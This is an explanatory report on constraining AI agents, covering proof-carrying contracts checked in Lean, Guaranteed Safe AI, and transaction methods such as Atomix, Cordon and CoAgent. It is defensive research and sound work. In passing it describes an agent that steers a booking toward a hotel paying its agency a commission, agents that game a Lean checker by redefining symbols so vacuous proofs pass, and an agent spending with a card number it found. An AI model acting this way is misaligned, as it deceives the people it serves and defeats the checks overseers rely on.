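The idea comes from the older problem of how to safely run a stranger's program. A digital signature shows who wrote the program, but a trusted author can still make mistakes. In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the recipient instead publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a program may perform and the condition each one requires. For instance, the program may read a memory address only if the policy's rules show the address is safe to read.

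An algorithm goes through the code instruction by instruction and combines these conditions into one logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The sender finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code. The recipient recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the attached proof proves it. If someone altered the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

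Necula's worked example is a short assembly-language routine that adds the numbers in a list. Its proof covers every list the routine could receive, so the recipient can check the proof once and then run the routine any number of times. Finding such a proof may take a long search, but checking it only means going through the steps. The recipient therefore has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the sender.

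*Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* applied the method to mobile agents, programs that move from one computer to another. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) later took up the idea for AI agents that work on data lakehouses, which are large stores of company data. An AI agent doesn't fit Necula's original scheme very well, because it chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, so there is no finished program to prove safe in advance. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore ask for a separate proof for each call.

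### From a contract to a permitted call

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange the three-night trip described earlier. The family cannot inspect the agent, and the agency may have interests of its own.

The two parties first agree on the clauses, which limit spending to 2,000 euros including fees, require a hotel rating of at least 7, and let the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The contract also contains a model of each tool, the relation D(i, s, s′) from earlier, which holds if a call with input i may take the system from state s to state s′. The model has to include the states the system passes through and any changes other people make during the call.

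The agent works inside a gateway called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the payment credentials. When the agent proposes a call, the Airlock derives the statement that the agent must prove. Write C(s) for "state s satisfies the clauses". For every state s that satisfies C and matches what the agent can see, the agent must prove:

D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every s′ such that D(i, s, s′)

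The second half means that every outcome the model allows satisfies the clauses. The first half requires the model to allow at least one outcome for the call, because the second half would be trivially true if there were none.

The agent then writes a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. It may use Lean's own automation or have another AI model write the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the Airlock runs the call and returns the result. If not, nothing runs and the agent gets an error message. It can then repair the proof or choose another call.

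The Airlock has to write the statement to be proved, because an agent that wrote its own could choose something easier to prove. Even then, a submission could redefine the symbols so that the required statement just means "true", and the checker would accept a valid proof that doesn't show the call stays within the limits. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* cites a 2026 report by Paglieri and colleagues of agents that exploited a Lean submission system in this way.

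In the paper's sample session, the agent tries to book the Hotel Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and can't be proved. The agent requests a rating from an AI model that both parties chose when they signed, and the model returns 5. A second request returns the same recorded rating. The Airlock neither has nor needs information about the commission.

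### Working out the budget

The agent then books the Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for 900 euros. Suppose it now tries to book a second hotel, which also has a good enough rating but may add a fee to the room price.

Let b be the total committed so far and q the most that the new booking can cost. The booking tool's model admits two results: the ledger of commitments stays as it is, or it gains an entry of q. The agent therefore has to prove that b ≤ 2,000 and b + q ≤ 2,000. The first part is true already, because the current state satisfies the clauses. With b = 900, the second part becomes:

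900 + q ≤ 2,000, so q ≤ 1,100

If the room costs p and the fee is at most f, then q = p + f. Here are two possible proposals, in euros:

| | Can pass | Cannot pass |
|---|---|---|
| Room, p | 500 | 1,080 |
| Highest fee, f | 40 | 40 |
| Highest cost, q | 540 | 1,120 |
| New total, 900 + q | 1,440 | 2,020 |

Lean can prove without help that 1,440 is at most 2,000. The second booking would bring the total to 1,980 if the hotel waived its fee and 2,020 if it didn't. The proof has to cover every outcome in the model, so it fails. The agent could instead cap the payment at 1,080 and leave out the fee. That proposal passes, but if the hotel charges the fee, the payment provider must refuse it, and the family may lose the room.

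Whether the agent can prove that a call stays within the limits also depends on what it can see. If the contract hid the running total from the agent, the proof would have to work for every total the clauses permit, including 2,000, so no booking that cost anything could pass.

The ledger counts commitments rather than receipts. The payment routine records the highest possible cost before it sends the instruction to the provider, and it keeps the entry even if the request times out. If the routine waited for receipts, the ledger might still show zero after the agent booked the Aurora. The agent could then prove that another 2,000 euros was affordable, and the family would owe 2,900 euros.

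### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper's main theorem concerns the world and not only the ledger. Write w(τ) for the state of the world at time τ and Safe(w) for the protection the parties want, which for the budget is that the provider has charged at most 2,000 euros. If seven assumptions hold, then:

for every agent, every sequence of calls and proofs, and every time τ from the start of the contract to its close, Safe(w(τ))

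The contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, each approved call keeps them true throughout, and a control routine in the Airlock keeps them true between calls. By induction, the recorded state satisfies the clauses at every moment. If the record describes the world correctly and the clauses are strong enough, the world is safe as well.

| Assumption | What has to be true | For the travel budget |
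|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts a proof only if it establishes the statement | Lean never accepts a proof that 2,020 ≤ 2,000 |
| Coverage | A tool's model includes every state a call can lead to | A booking adds no more to the ledger than its stated cap |
| Initialisation and control | The contract starts within its clauses, and the control routine keeps it there | The ledger starts within the budget and stays there between calls |
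| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call that the proof covers, and runs it once | A booking for 540 cannot become one for 1,120 after the check |
| Fidelity | The record stays true of the world | The provider never charges more than the ledger has set aside |
| Adequacy | A true record that satisfies the clauses implies the stated protection | If the amounts set aside total at most 2,000, so do the charges |
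| Isolation | The agent can affect the world only through the Airlock | The agent has no card number and no network route of its own |

None of these assumptions is about what the agent wants. A proof's validity doesn't depend on whether the agent that submits it is honest or understands the task, and a false statement has no valid proof. The only assumption about the agent is isolation, which concerns its access. Isolation also lets developers study each tool without running an agent and apply the results to any agent, so a company that switches to a newer AI model doesn't have to justify the tool models again.

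Control is easy to overlook because the agent plays no part in it. Some costs grow even while the agent does nothing. In the paper's example, an agent runs jobs on rented computers. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost up to 100 euros an hour, and stopping them takes up to an hour. Before the control routine waits another hour, it checks that the remaining budget covers both that hour and the shutdown. At a bill of 800 euros it can wait, because the hour and the shutdown add at most 200. At 900 it must stop the jobs at once, which keeps the final bill to at most 1,000.

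### What the real system has to provide

Isolation requires a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except to the company that runs the model, if the contract permits it. PocketOS would have failed this requirement because of a single token in a file. The company that runs the model receives whatever the agent reads, so if the contract keeps a document secret from everyone but the consulate, the parties have to decide whether that company may see it.

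Suppose isolation fails when the ledger stands at 1,900 euros, and the agent spends another 500 with a card number it has found. If the ledger still reads 1,900, fidelity has failed because the ledger no longer matches actual spending. If the ledger changes to 2,400, the payment has broken the clause, and the tool models should have included that possibility. But if the models allowed for such payments during every call, no proof would be possible, so the system would be safe but the agent could do nothing.

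A proof covers everything a call might do only if the tool's model includes every effect the call can have. Suppose a contract requires a usable backup of every production volume, but the model of volumeDelete omits the fact that deleting a volume also deletes the backups stored on it. An agent could then give a valid proof that the backups would survive a call that would actually destroy them. The checker would accept the proof because it compares the proof with the model and can't compare the model with Railway's servers. Tools therefore still need to be checked against their specifications, even when agents provide proofs.

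The paper uses "fidelity" more narrowly than this report has so far, to mean that the records stay true. Whether a tool's model includes its effects is a separate question, called coverage. For payments, fidelity requires that only the Airlock's routine issue payment instructions, each after making its ledger entry, and that the provider never charge more than an instruction allows. The parties can verify the first condition by examining the software and checking who holds the credentials. For the second, they rely on a promise by the provider, which is another company. If the provider tolerates small overruns, the routine has to add the tolerance to every ledger entry.

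Booking records are harder to keep true. A secure connection can show that a confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will hold the room. If the record covers only the fact that the service issued a confirmation, it stays true whatever the hotel does. But the family wants a room, so the contract also needs to include the hotel's commitment to hold it until a stated date.

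Adequacy for the budget is a matter of arithmetic. Write aⱼ for the amount charged under payment j and rⱼ for the amount set aside for it:

Σ aⱼ ≤ Σ rⱼ ≤ 2,000

This shows that the clause secures the stated protection, but the parties may have stated the wrong protection, as in the trip whose flight and hotel dates don't match. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties review the assumptions before signing and record which they have proved, which a named company is responsible for, and which risks they accept.

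The theorem doesn't guarantee that the trip gets booked, because an agent that finds no proofs makes no calls. The family separately deposits the agency's fee of 300 euros, which the Airlock releases when the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place. If the agent hasn't proved this within 30 days, the Airlock begins to close the contract and refund the deposit.

### Proofs and authorisation policies

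Most systems for limiting agents use an authorisation policy, a set of rules that specify which calls may run. To be sure that the policy prevents a particular harm, its author has to foresee every situation in which a permitted call could cause that harm. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* compares this with driving, where it is easy to state "no collisions" but much harder to list every situation in which braking, accelerating or steering would lead to one. If the agent has to supply proofs, the parties state only the condition, and the agent must prove that its next action satisfies it.

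The paper illustrates the difference with a rule that caps each of the three nights at 600 euros. This keeps the trip within budget, since the total can't exceed 1,800 euros. But it also rules out a plan of 900, 500 and 500 euros, whose total of 1,900 is still within budget.

This is a weak alternative, however. A rule that compares the running total with 2,000 would accept the plan. The Airlock derives this same condition, and an ordinary monitor can check it without any proof. The budget example therefore illustrates well how the method works, but it offers little evidence that the method is needed.

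The argument is stronger where no program can decide in every case whether a call is safe. The paper proves that any safe rule, given the same models and the same information, accepts only calls whose required statement is true. If no program can decide those statements in general, every safe automatic rule must refuse some safe calls, but an agent could still make those calls if it found a proof. It is unclear how often this would matter in practice. A program can check the clauses in the travel contract using addition, a list of approved recipients and a comparison with 7.

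Foresight is also still necessary. A policy's author has to foresee harmful situations, and a tool model's author has to foresee the tool's effects. The work of modeling a tool is probably easier to share, because one careful model of a payment service can support many contracts with different budgets and goals. But the model could still be wrong, and an omission would affect every contract that used it.

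### The costs of proving

No general procedure can prove or disprove every statement that a contract might require, and even a true statement may be hard to prove. The state may also change while the agent works on a proof, so each request specifies how many cycles of the control routine may pass before the call runs. The proof must cover every change that could occur in that period. Allowing more cycles gives the agent more time, but more states become possible, which can make the statement harder to prove or even false.

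Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and theorems in Lean, so a computer has checked the mathematics. They leave evaluating practical use to later work, which would have to measure how often contracts fail to capture what people meant, how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire before they do, and how the system's overhead compares with that of other safeguards. They add that such a test must report completed tasks alongside violations, because a system that refused every call would otherwise get a perfect score.

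The nearest evidence comes from Soteria, whose advantage with GPT-5.4-mini depended on how many retries the model had to produce a plan the verifier would accept. Soteria's plans covered whole tasks, and a proof about a single booking should be much easier. But the result suggests that a weaker model could lose much of the benefit by failing to produce proofs that the checker accepts.

A more serious limit for shared systems is that the paper covers one agent under one contract. It leaves several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper. The theorem already allows for changes by other people, provided somebody can bound them. If relatives may spend up to 300 euros of the same budget while a call runs, the condition for the second booking becomes:

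900 + 300 + q ≤ 2,000, so q ≤ 800

This works only if something enforces a 300-euro limit on the relatives' spending. If a second agent can spend any amount from the same account, no booking can pass the check.

The paper's result on combining tools has a similar restriction. Developers can package a tool with its model and the proofs about it, and the result shows when the proofs for two packages remain valid together. The packages must describe separate resources, such as a payment account and a booking service, and running one must not cause changes that the other's proofs rule out. Two payment providers can serve one budget, because the contract can require that the amounts set aside with each total no more than 2,000 euros. The result doesn't cover two tools that write to the same database table. The paper mentions other branches of logic that might extend the result to shared resources,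 but does not develop them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, describes an earlier, more ambitious version of the plan to model the possible effects, state what is acceptable and check a proof. It covers a family of approaches that use three components to give a quantitative guarantee that an AI system is safe. A world model describes how the system's surroundings may change, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the travel contract, the tool models serve as the world model, the clauses as the specification, and Lean's checker as the verifier.

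The best-known attempt to build this is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally planned to demonstrate the approach in safety-critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, the programme's director at the time said he had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine-learning part because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end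 of 2027.

Critics have objected most to the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a forum post that defends the approach, lists "You can't get a good enough world model" among the objections. The post claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, and accepts that it may fail. A commenter called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build a model that includes everything that might happen and still rules anything out.

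These two requirements are in tension, as soundness and usefulness were for single tools. A model for an AI system that advises millions of people would have to cover what those people might do with the advice, and nobody knows how to write such a model so that it is both complete and useful.

The same critic argued that monitoring the system as it runs would be pointless if one believed the guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on its assumptions, and comparing the ledger with the payment provider's statements may show that an assumption has failed.

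The reply to the modelling objection is that an interface with a few tools is much easier to model than the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that the model need not be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification. A proof that the trip stays within budget needs a model of the ledger, the payment instructions and the provider's limits. The model can leave out why the agent prefers one hotel, what the hotel does with the money, and everything else about the trip. The modelling task is also finite for volumeDelete, where the model has to cover volumes, backups, the services that use them, and whatever other people can change during the call.

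How well this reply works depends on the tool. The calendar agent's email can embarrass someone because of what a colleague infers from it, and a model of the mail server doesn't include the colleague. The contract can limit who receives which data, but it can't guarantee how the data affects the reader. A shell can do so much that modelling it is nearly as hard as the original problem.

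## Can effects on shared resources be ordered, held back or undone?

An agent has 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel, and both calls succeed. The bookings cost 1,600 euros together, so the agent gives up on the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses 900 euros.

Trofimov and Novikov use this example to show that calls that each work correctly can still do damage together. Either booking alone would have fitted the budget. The agent could have avoided the loss by making the bookings one at a time and checking the total in between, or by holding both until it had checked. It could also have undone them afterwards if the airline gave refunds. How well these remedies work depends on what the tools offer.

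### What happened and what the caller knows

If the connection drops just after an agent sends a payment, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Trofimov and Novikov's model therefore keeps two records. One lists the effects that occurred in the world, including those that outsiders caused. The other lists each attempt as "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown", based on what the runtime (the program that passes the agent's calls to the tools) observed.

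The model groups calls into workflows, such as "book the trip". A workflow ends by committing, which makes its results final, or by aborting. An effect survives if it occurred and no later action cancelled it. The execution is safe if the surviving effects match how the workflow ended. The trip aborted but the flight booking survived, so that execution was unsafe.

Trofimov and Novikov describe eight ways for this to go wrong, which they call anomalies. Three of them arise when the runtime doesn't know an outcome and acts anyway. In this trace, it repeats a payment:

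| Call | In the world | What the runtime observes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the invoice | The payment goes through | No reply, so the outcome is unknown |
| Pay the invoice again | A second payment goes through | Confirmed |

The customer has paid twice, but the runtime has confirmation of only one payment. The runtime could instead have committed on the assumption that the first payment had worked, which would be wrong if it had failed. It could also have requested a refund to be safe, but it might then have received money back for a payment that never took place. Waiting or asking a person would have caused none of these anomalies.

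Another three concern the relation between a workflow's effects and its end. The trip is an example:

```
book flight     ticket issued, non-refundable
book hotel      room reserved
check total     1,600 > 1,500, so the workflow aborts
cancel hotel    reservation cancelled
cancel flight   no refund; the ticket survives
```

An effect can also happen too early, as when a company sends a job offer before a manager has approved it and the manager then refuses. A lasting effect can depend on one that the agent later withdraws. For instance, an agent exploring two plans at once might send invitations that name a meeting room, then drop the plan under which it reserved the room and cancel the reservation.

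The last two involve someone outside the workflow. Here two agents edit the same file:

```
agent 1 reads version B
agent 2 reads version B
agent 1 publishes B with its own changes
agent 2 publishes B with its own changes; agent 1's are gone
```

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces a silent loss of this general kind in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test. The remaining anomaly occurs when an outsider reacts to an effect before the agent cancels it, as when a supplier starts work on an order that the agent then withdraws.

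Each anomaly requires something different from the tool's interface:

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | What the interface must offer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | One action takes effect twice | A way to recognise repeats, such as an identifier for each action |
| Missing effect | A workflow commits without an effect it needed | A reliable way to look up outcomes, and a joint commit if there are several effects |
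| Orphaned compensation | The runtime cancels something that may not have happened | A way to settle the outcome before cancelling |
| Residue | An aborted workflow leaves an effect behind | A cancellation that works, or a way to hold the effect back |
| Premature effect | An effect that may not last goes out too early | A quote, a trial run or a provisional hold |
| Contaminated effect | A lasting effect depends on one that gets withdrawn | Stable identifiers for tracing the dependence, and a way to delay the commit |
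| Conflicting effects | Two agents' effects clash, and their order decides the result | Coordination at the shared resource |
| Phantom compensation | An outsider's reaction outlasts the effect that prompted it | Control over who can see an effect, and when |

MCP's annotations do not fully express any of these capabilities. The closest is the idempotence hint, which marks an action as safe to repeat but does not supply an identifier for it. In November 2025, MCP added an experimental feature called tasks, which gives the caller a handle for checking on a long-running call. The handle helps the caller determine the call's outcome, but the reply containing it can also get lost.

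The catalogue assumes that tools' declarations are correct, and it doesn't cover errors caused by reading out-of-date information. Both limitations matter below.

### Repeating, cancelling, holding and reordering

A call f is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, that is, if f(f(s)) = f(s) for every state s. MCP's idempotency hint uses the term in this sense. A runtime that gets no reply to such a call can safely repeat it, provided nobody has changed the resource between the two attempts.

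Compensation is a later action, such as a refund, meant to cancel an earlier one. Staging holds back an effect until the runtime has determined whether the workflow will commit. Railway's 48-hour undo window works somewhat like staging, because the service accepts a deletion but delays making it permanent.

Two calls f and g commute if their order makes no difference, so that f(g(s)) = g(f(s)) for any state s. Commutativity is independent of idempotence, which means that repeating a call has no further effect. If a counter stands at 10 and two agents each add 1, it ends at 12 whichever goes first, so the additions commute. But if one agent gets no reply and repeats its addition, the counter ends at 13, so adding 1 is not idempotent. Deleting a file is idempotent, since a second deletion changes nothing, but it doesn't commute with writing to the file. If the write comes first, the file ends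 up deleted, but if the deletion comes first, the write may recreate it.

Whether a tool call commutes depends on the other call, so a tool's author can't just label the tool "commutative". Adding 1 commutes with adding 1 but not with doubling, since (10 + 1) × 2 is 22 and 10 × 2 + 1 is 21. It can also depend on the resource's state. Two withdrawals of 60 euros commute if the account holds 200 euros, but if it holds 100, only the first can succeed. Rules given to one agent can't guarantee that its calls commute, because they don't determine what other agents will do to the same account. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that commutativity has to be declared at the resource, which receives all the operations.

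Databases handle the withdrawal problem with a method called escrow, which sets money aside before anyone spends it, as the Airlock's ledger did. If the travel budget worked this way, the flight request would reserve 900 euros and leave 600. The request for the 700-euro hotel would then fail before the agent booked it. If the hotel request had arrived first, the flight request would have failed instead.

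### Sagas

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. To achieve this, the database may lock the records involved until the transaction ends, which becomes impractical when a job takes hours. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, which they called a saga. It splits the job into steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each of which is a short transaction with its own compensation C₁, C₂, C₃. If the third step fails, the system cancels the first two in reverse order:

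T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁

Other users can see and act on the results of T₁ and T₂ before the system cancels them. The compensations also don't have to restore the exact earlier state. A refunded customer has the money back, but the bank statement lists both the payment and the refund.

Sagas are useful for agents because models are slow and outside services rarely let a caller lock their records. But a saga needs a compensation for every step, and the airline in the example doesn't offer one. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) restates the usual guarantees of database transactions for agents, with the same gap. If a transaction fails, the system rolls back or compensates its "recoverable effects", which would not include the flight. The paper's own system runs data analysis tasks in a workspace it controls, where it can throw away a failed attempt.

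### Holding effects back

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) handles an effect according to whether it can be undone. For each tool, a developer writes a small adapter that identifies the resources a call touches and classifies its effect. If the effect is reversible, like a refundable reservation, Atomix makes the call at once and compensates if the workflow aborts. It delays effects that can wait, such as a change to a local file, until the commit. It also holds back irreversible effects, such as emails, and notifies the agent that the message is queued.

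A transaction in Atomix usually covers one phase of an agent's work. While the agent makes its calls, Atomix records everything the transaction reads or changes. Once all the calls have returned, the program coordinating the agents seals the transaction, so that nothing more can join it. Atomix then waits for earlier transactions that use the same resources. Each transaction T has a number e(T) that gives its place in the order, and each resource r has a "frontier", which reaches a number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. T may commit only if:

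frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

For example, if transactions 5 and 7 involve the same customer's order, 7 has to wait for 5. It doesn't wait for transaction 6, which involves a different order. If transaction 5 changes something that 7 has already read, 7 aborts and tries again.

A developer could prevent the loss in the trip example by classifying the non-refundable ticket as irreversible and adding a budget check before the commit. The check would fail, so Atomix would not buy the ticket. However, the agent must plan the rest of the trip without a confirmed seat, and the fare may rise in the meantime. If the developer classified the ticket as reversible instead, Atomix would buy it immediately and the customer would still lose the money.

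Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with workflows that should have aborted before an email went out. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, such as a failed tool or an out-of-date read. The number of emails that escaped, out of 500, was:

| Method | Emails sent by mistake |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| Atomix with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
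| Replay from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Atomix let no unwanted email escape, and like every other method, it still delivered all 500 legitimate ones. Two older methods also let none escape, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code for the tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

In another test, four agents handled the same customer's order, and some tried to cancel it while others changed its address. Locking the order only during each call allowed an average of 4.9 conflicts per run, because another agent could act between an agent's read and its write. Atomix had none in 100 runs. Locking the order for the whole workflow also prevented conflicts, but it made agents wait an average of 112 milliseconds. The planning pause was artificial, and the wait would be much longer with a model that takes minutes to plan.

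Atomix has a smaller advantage over older methods in recovering from faults. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 30 customer-service tasks and made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%. It completed 17 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with checkpoint replay and at most two with each of the other six methods. In a test that combined faults, conflicts and emails at the same fault rate, 65% of runs with Atomix were free of errors. Three older methods reached 62% or 63%, too close to Atomix's result to rule out chance. Atomix's advantages in that test were less waiting, less code and fewer rejected commits.

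All these results depend on accurate adapters. When the researchers made adapters list too few resources, 66 of 200 runs produced conflicts, and a wrong effect class let 17 of 200 irreversible effects escape.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the effects of a whole task. It puts file changes in a separate copy, which the agent sees as if it were the real workspace, and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which results each change or message came from. At the end, it checks everything together, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

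Cordon can catch a message that looks harmless by itself. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and block it, even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

Working on a copy also helps with shell commands, whose effects are hard to limit in advance. Cordon runs a command on the copy, with network access blocked by default, and compares the files before and after. In one test, a clean-up command would have deleted many files in a folder the agent was allowed to change. Cordon discarded the deletions because they exceeded its limit. This would not work for a command that deletes a Railway volume, because the call has to reach Railway's servers, which Cordon can't copy, and it takes effect there.

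Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent did something forbidden in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as tool rules and output filters, stopped 14, detected five more only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built both the workflows and the stand-ins, and the workflows contain the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how often it would miss a risk elsewhere.

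The test of undoing is more informative. In 15 trials with five prepared failures, Cordon restored the workspace well enough for the task to continue every time. Git's restore and reset commands never did, mainly because they leave behind files that git doesn't track. Deleting those files as well worked in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. On ordinary tasks, Cordon made no clear difference to the success rate. On the risky workflows, tasks took an average of 31 seconds with Cordon if someone approved every request, and 26 seconds without it.

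If Cordon crashes while sending a message, it can still be unclear whether the message was sent. Cordon resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise it leaves the case for someone to review, which avoids a duplicate but may leave the task unfinished.

### Putting agents in order

Some agents can't work on a copy because they need to observe how a live system responds. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs software services across many computers. Agent A has to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B has to make a trial copy of a service called "geo", and the copy will receive a little live traffic at the next release.

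```
A lists the services and finds three faulty ones, including geo
B reads geo's version, which is still the faulty one
B creates the trial copy with the faulty version
A repairs the three services on its list
```

Both agents report success, but the trial copy still has the faulty version. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version. If B had finished first, A would have found the trial copy and repaired it too. The agents changed different objects, so giving each its own set of objects to change would not have helped. The problem came from what they read, so Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue does not cover it.

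Database researchers call the result of concurrent transactions serializable if running them one at a time, in some order, could have produced it. Databases usually ensure this with locks, or by checking for conflicts at the end and restarting any transaction that had one. When a transaction includes minutes of work by a model, locks can keep other transactions waiting for minutes, and a restart can discard the model's work.

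CoAgent instead ranks the agents before they start and aims for the result they would have produced by running one at a time in that order. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the later one, which decides whether the change affects its work and repairs only the affected part. In the Kubernetes example, when A repairs geo, B receives a notice and corrects its copy with a single call. The run takes 32.8 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents work one after the other.

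Writes can also arrive in the wrong order. Two additions give the same total in either order, but other changes may have to be undone and made again. In CoAgent, every tool that changes something therefore has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that makes the change, and one that can reverse it. Before dropping a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and contents. CoAgent erases this saved material when the agent's session commits, so it can be used to correct a wrong order but not to reverse a mistaken deletion that a customer discovers the next day. For an irreversible call such as a payment, CoAgent makes the agent wait until all earlier-ranked agents have committed.

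Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from two benchmarks, one simulating office work and one using a live Kubernetes cluster. They gave each task a second agent whose work would clash with it, and ran each pair ten times under each method:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5× | 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
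| Restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run, 1.83× the token cost |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | about 95% of runs correct, 1.15× the token cost |

In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, an agent received a notice and misjudged whether it mattered. The paper's proof that results are serializable assumes this never happens. CoAgent therefore depends on the model's judgement, unlike locks, and a 5% error rate may be acceptable for calendar entries but not for payments.

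Restarts may also add less overhead than these figures suggest. Khan tested a similar method and found overhead on only one of three workloads, where it used about 8% more tokens. Locks used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ranking of the methods seems to depend heavily on the workload and on how much work a restart discards.

CoAgent needs a specification of what each tool reads and writes, so it can't give its agents an ordinary shell. The Kubernetes cluster offered only a shell, so a second AI agent built the tools, including their lists of affected objects and their undo scripts. It built 25 tools over 71 tasks, and agents using them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a shell. All 12 tools that made changes had an undo script that ran, though a script can run without restoring everything.

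According to Trofimov and Novikov, no existing runtime covers all eight anomalies, and none can control how outsiders react. They also point out that Atomix, Cordon and CoAgent each rely on declarations that their own developers attach to tools. A developer who switches from one to another has to rewrite these declarations because there is no shared standard for them.

### Specifying what others may do

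These systems deal with clashes while agents run. Other methods can prove in advance that programs sharing data won't interfere with each other. One is rely-guarantee reasoning, which Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s. It adds two conditions to a program's precondition and postcondition. The rely condition R describes the changes that other programs may make while this one runs, and the guarantee G describes the changes that this program may make.

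A program may depend on a fact P only if P is stable, which means that no change allowed by R can make it false:

if P(s) and R(s, s′), then P(s′)

Two programs can safely run together if each one's guarantee (G) implies the condition the other relies on (R), so G₁ must imply R₂ and G₂ must imply R₁.

Suppose one agent books the flight and another books the hotel. Let f be the amount committed to flights and h the amount committed to hotels, both starting at zero. Before booking a 900-euro flight, the flight agent needs h to be at most 600. If the hotel agent guarantees only that it will spend no more than 700, this condition isn't stable, because the hotel agent could spend 700 after the flight agent finds that h is zero but before the flight is booked. The proof then fails, which reveals the problem before either agent spends anything.

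The pair becomes safe if the agents divide the budget:

| | Flight agent | Hotel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on | h ≤ 600, and nobody else changes f | f ≤ 900, and nobody else changes h |
| Guarantees | f ≤ 900, and it leaves h alone | h ≤ 600, and it leaves f alone |

Each agent's guarantee implies what the other agent relies on, and f + h can't exceed 1,500 however the calls interleave. A monitor that enforces the hotel agent's guarantee will refuse the 700-euro room. The separate limits make the budget less flexible. If the flight costs 500 euros, the hotel agent still can't spend more than 600, although 1,000 euros are left.

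Separation logic approaches the problem through ownership. John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed it from Hoare's logic for programs that change data in memory. As *Agentic Separation Logic Specification Synthesis* (2026) explains, the formula x ↦ n means that memory cell x contains n, and P ∗ Q means that P and Q describe parts of memory that don't overlap. The logic's frame rule, which *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) presents as its solution to the frame problem, is:

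if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F}

If command C needs only the part of memory that P describes, any separate part F stays as it was. An author who proves that volumeDelete(v) works while owning only v therefore doesn't have to list the other nineteen volumes. A similar rule covers two programs that run at the same time (written C₁ ∥ C₂):

if {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, then {P₁ ∗ P₂} C₁ ∥ C₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}

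What a program owns need not be memory. It could be permission to spend, so the two agents could split the budget like this:

budget(1,500) = budget(900) ∗ budget(600)

This has the same drawback as the fixed limits in the table. The agents can instead keep a single pool of money by protecting the total with a lock. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which verifies a small operating system, specifies locks in terms of the resources a program must hold to use them. In the trip example, a program that acquires the lock would gain ownership of the total, and would have to show that the total is still no more than 1,500 euros before releasing the lock. The booking tool would hold the lock only while it checked the total and set the money aside, and not while a model runs, which is why locks are so slow in CoAgent's tests. The first agent to acquire the lock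 would get the money it asked for, and the other would be limited to what was left.

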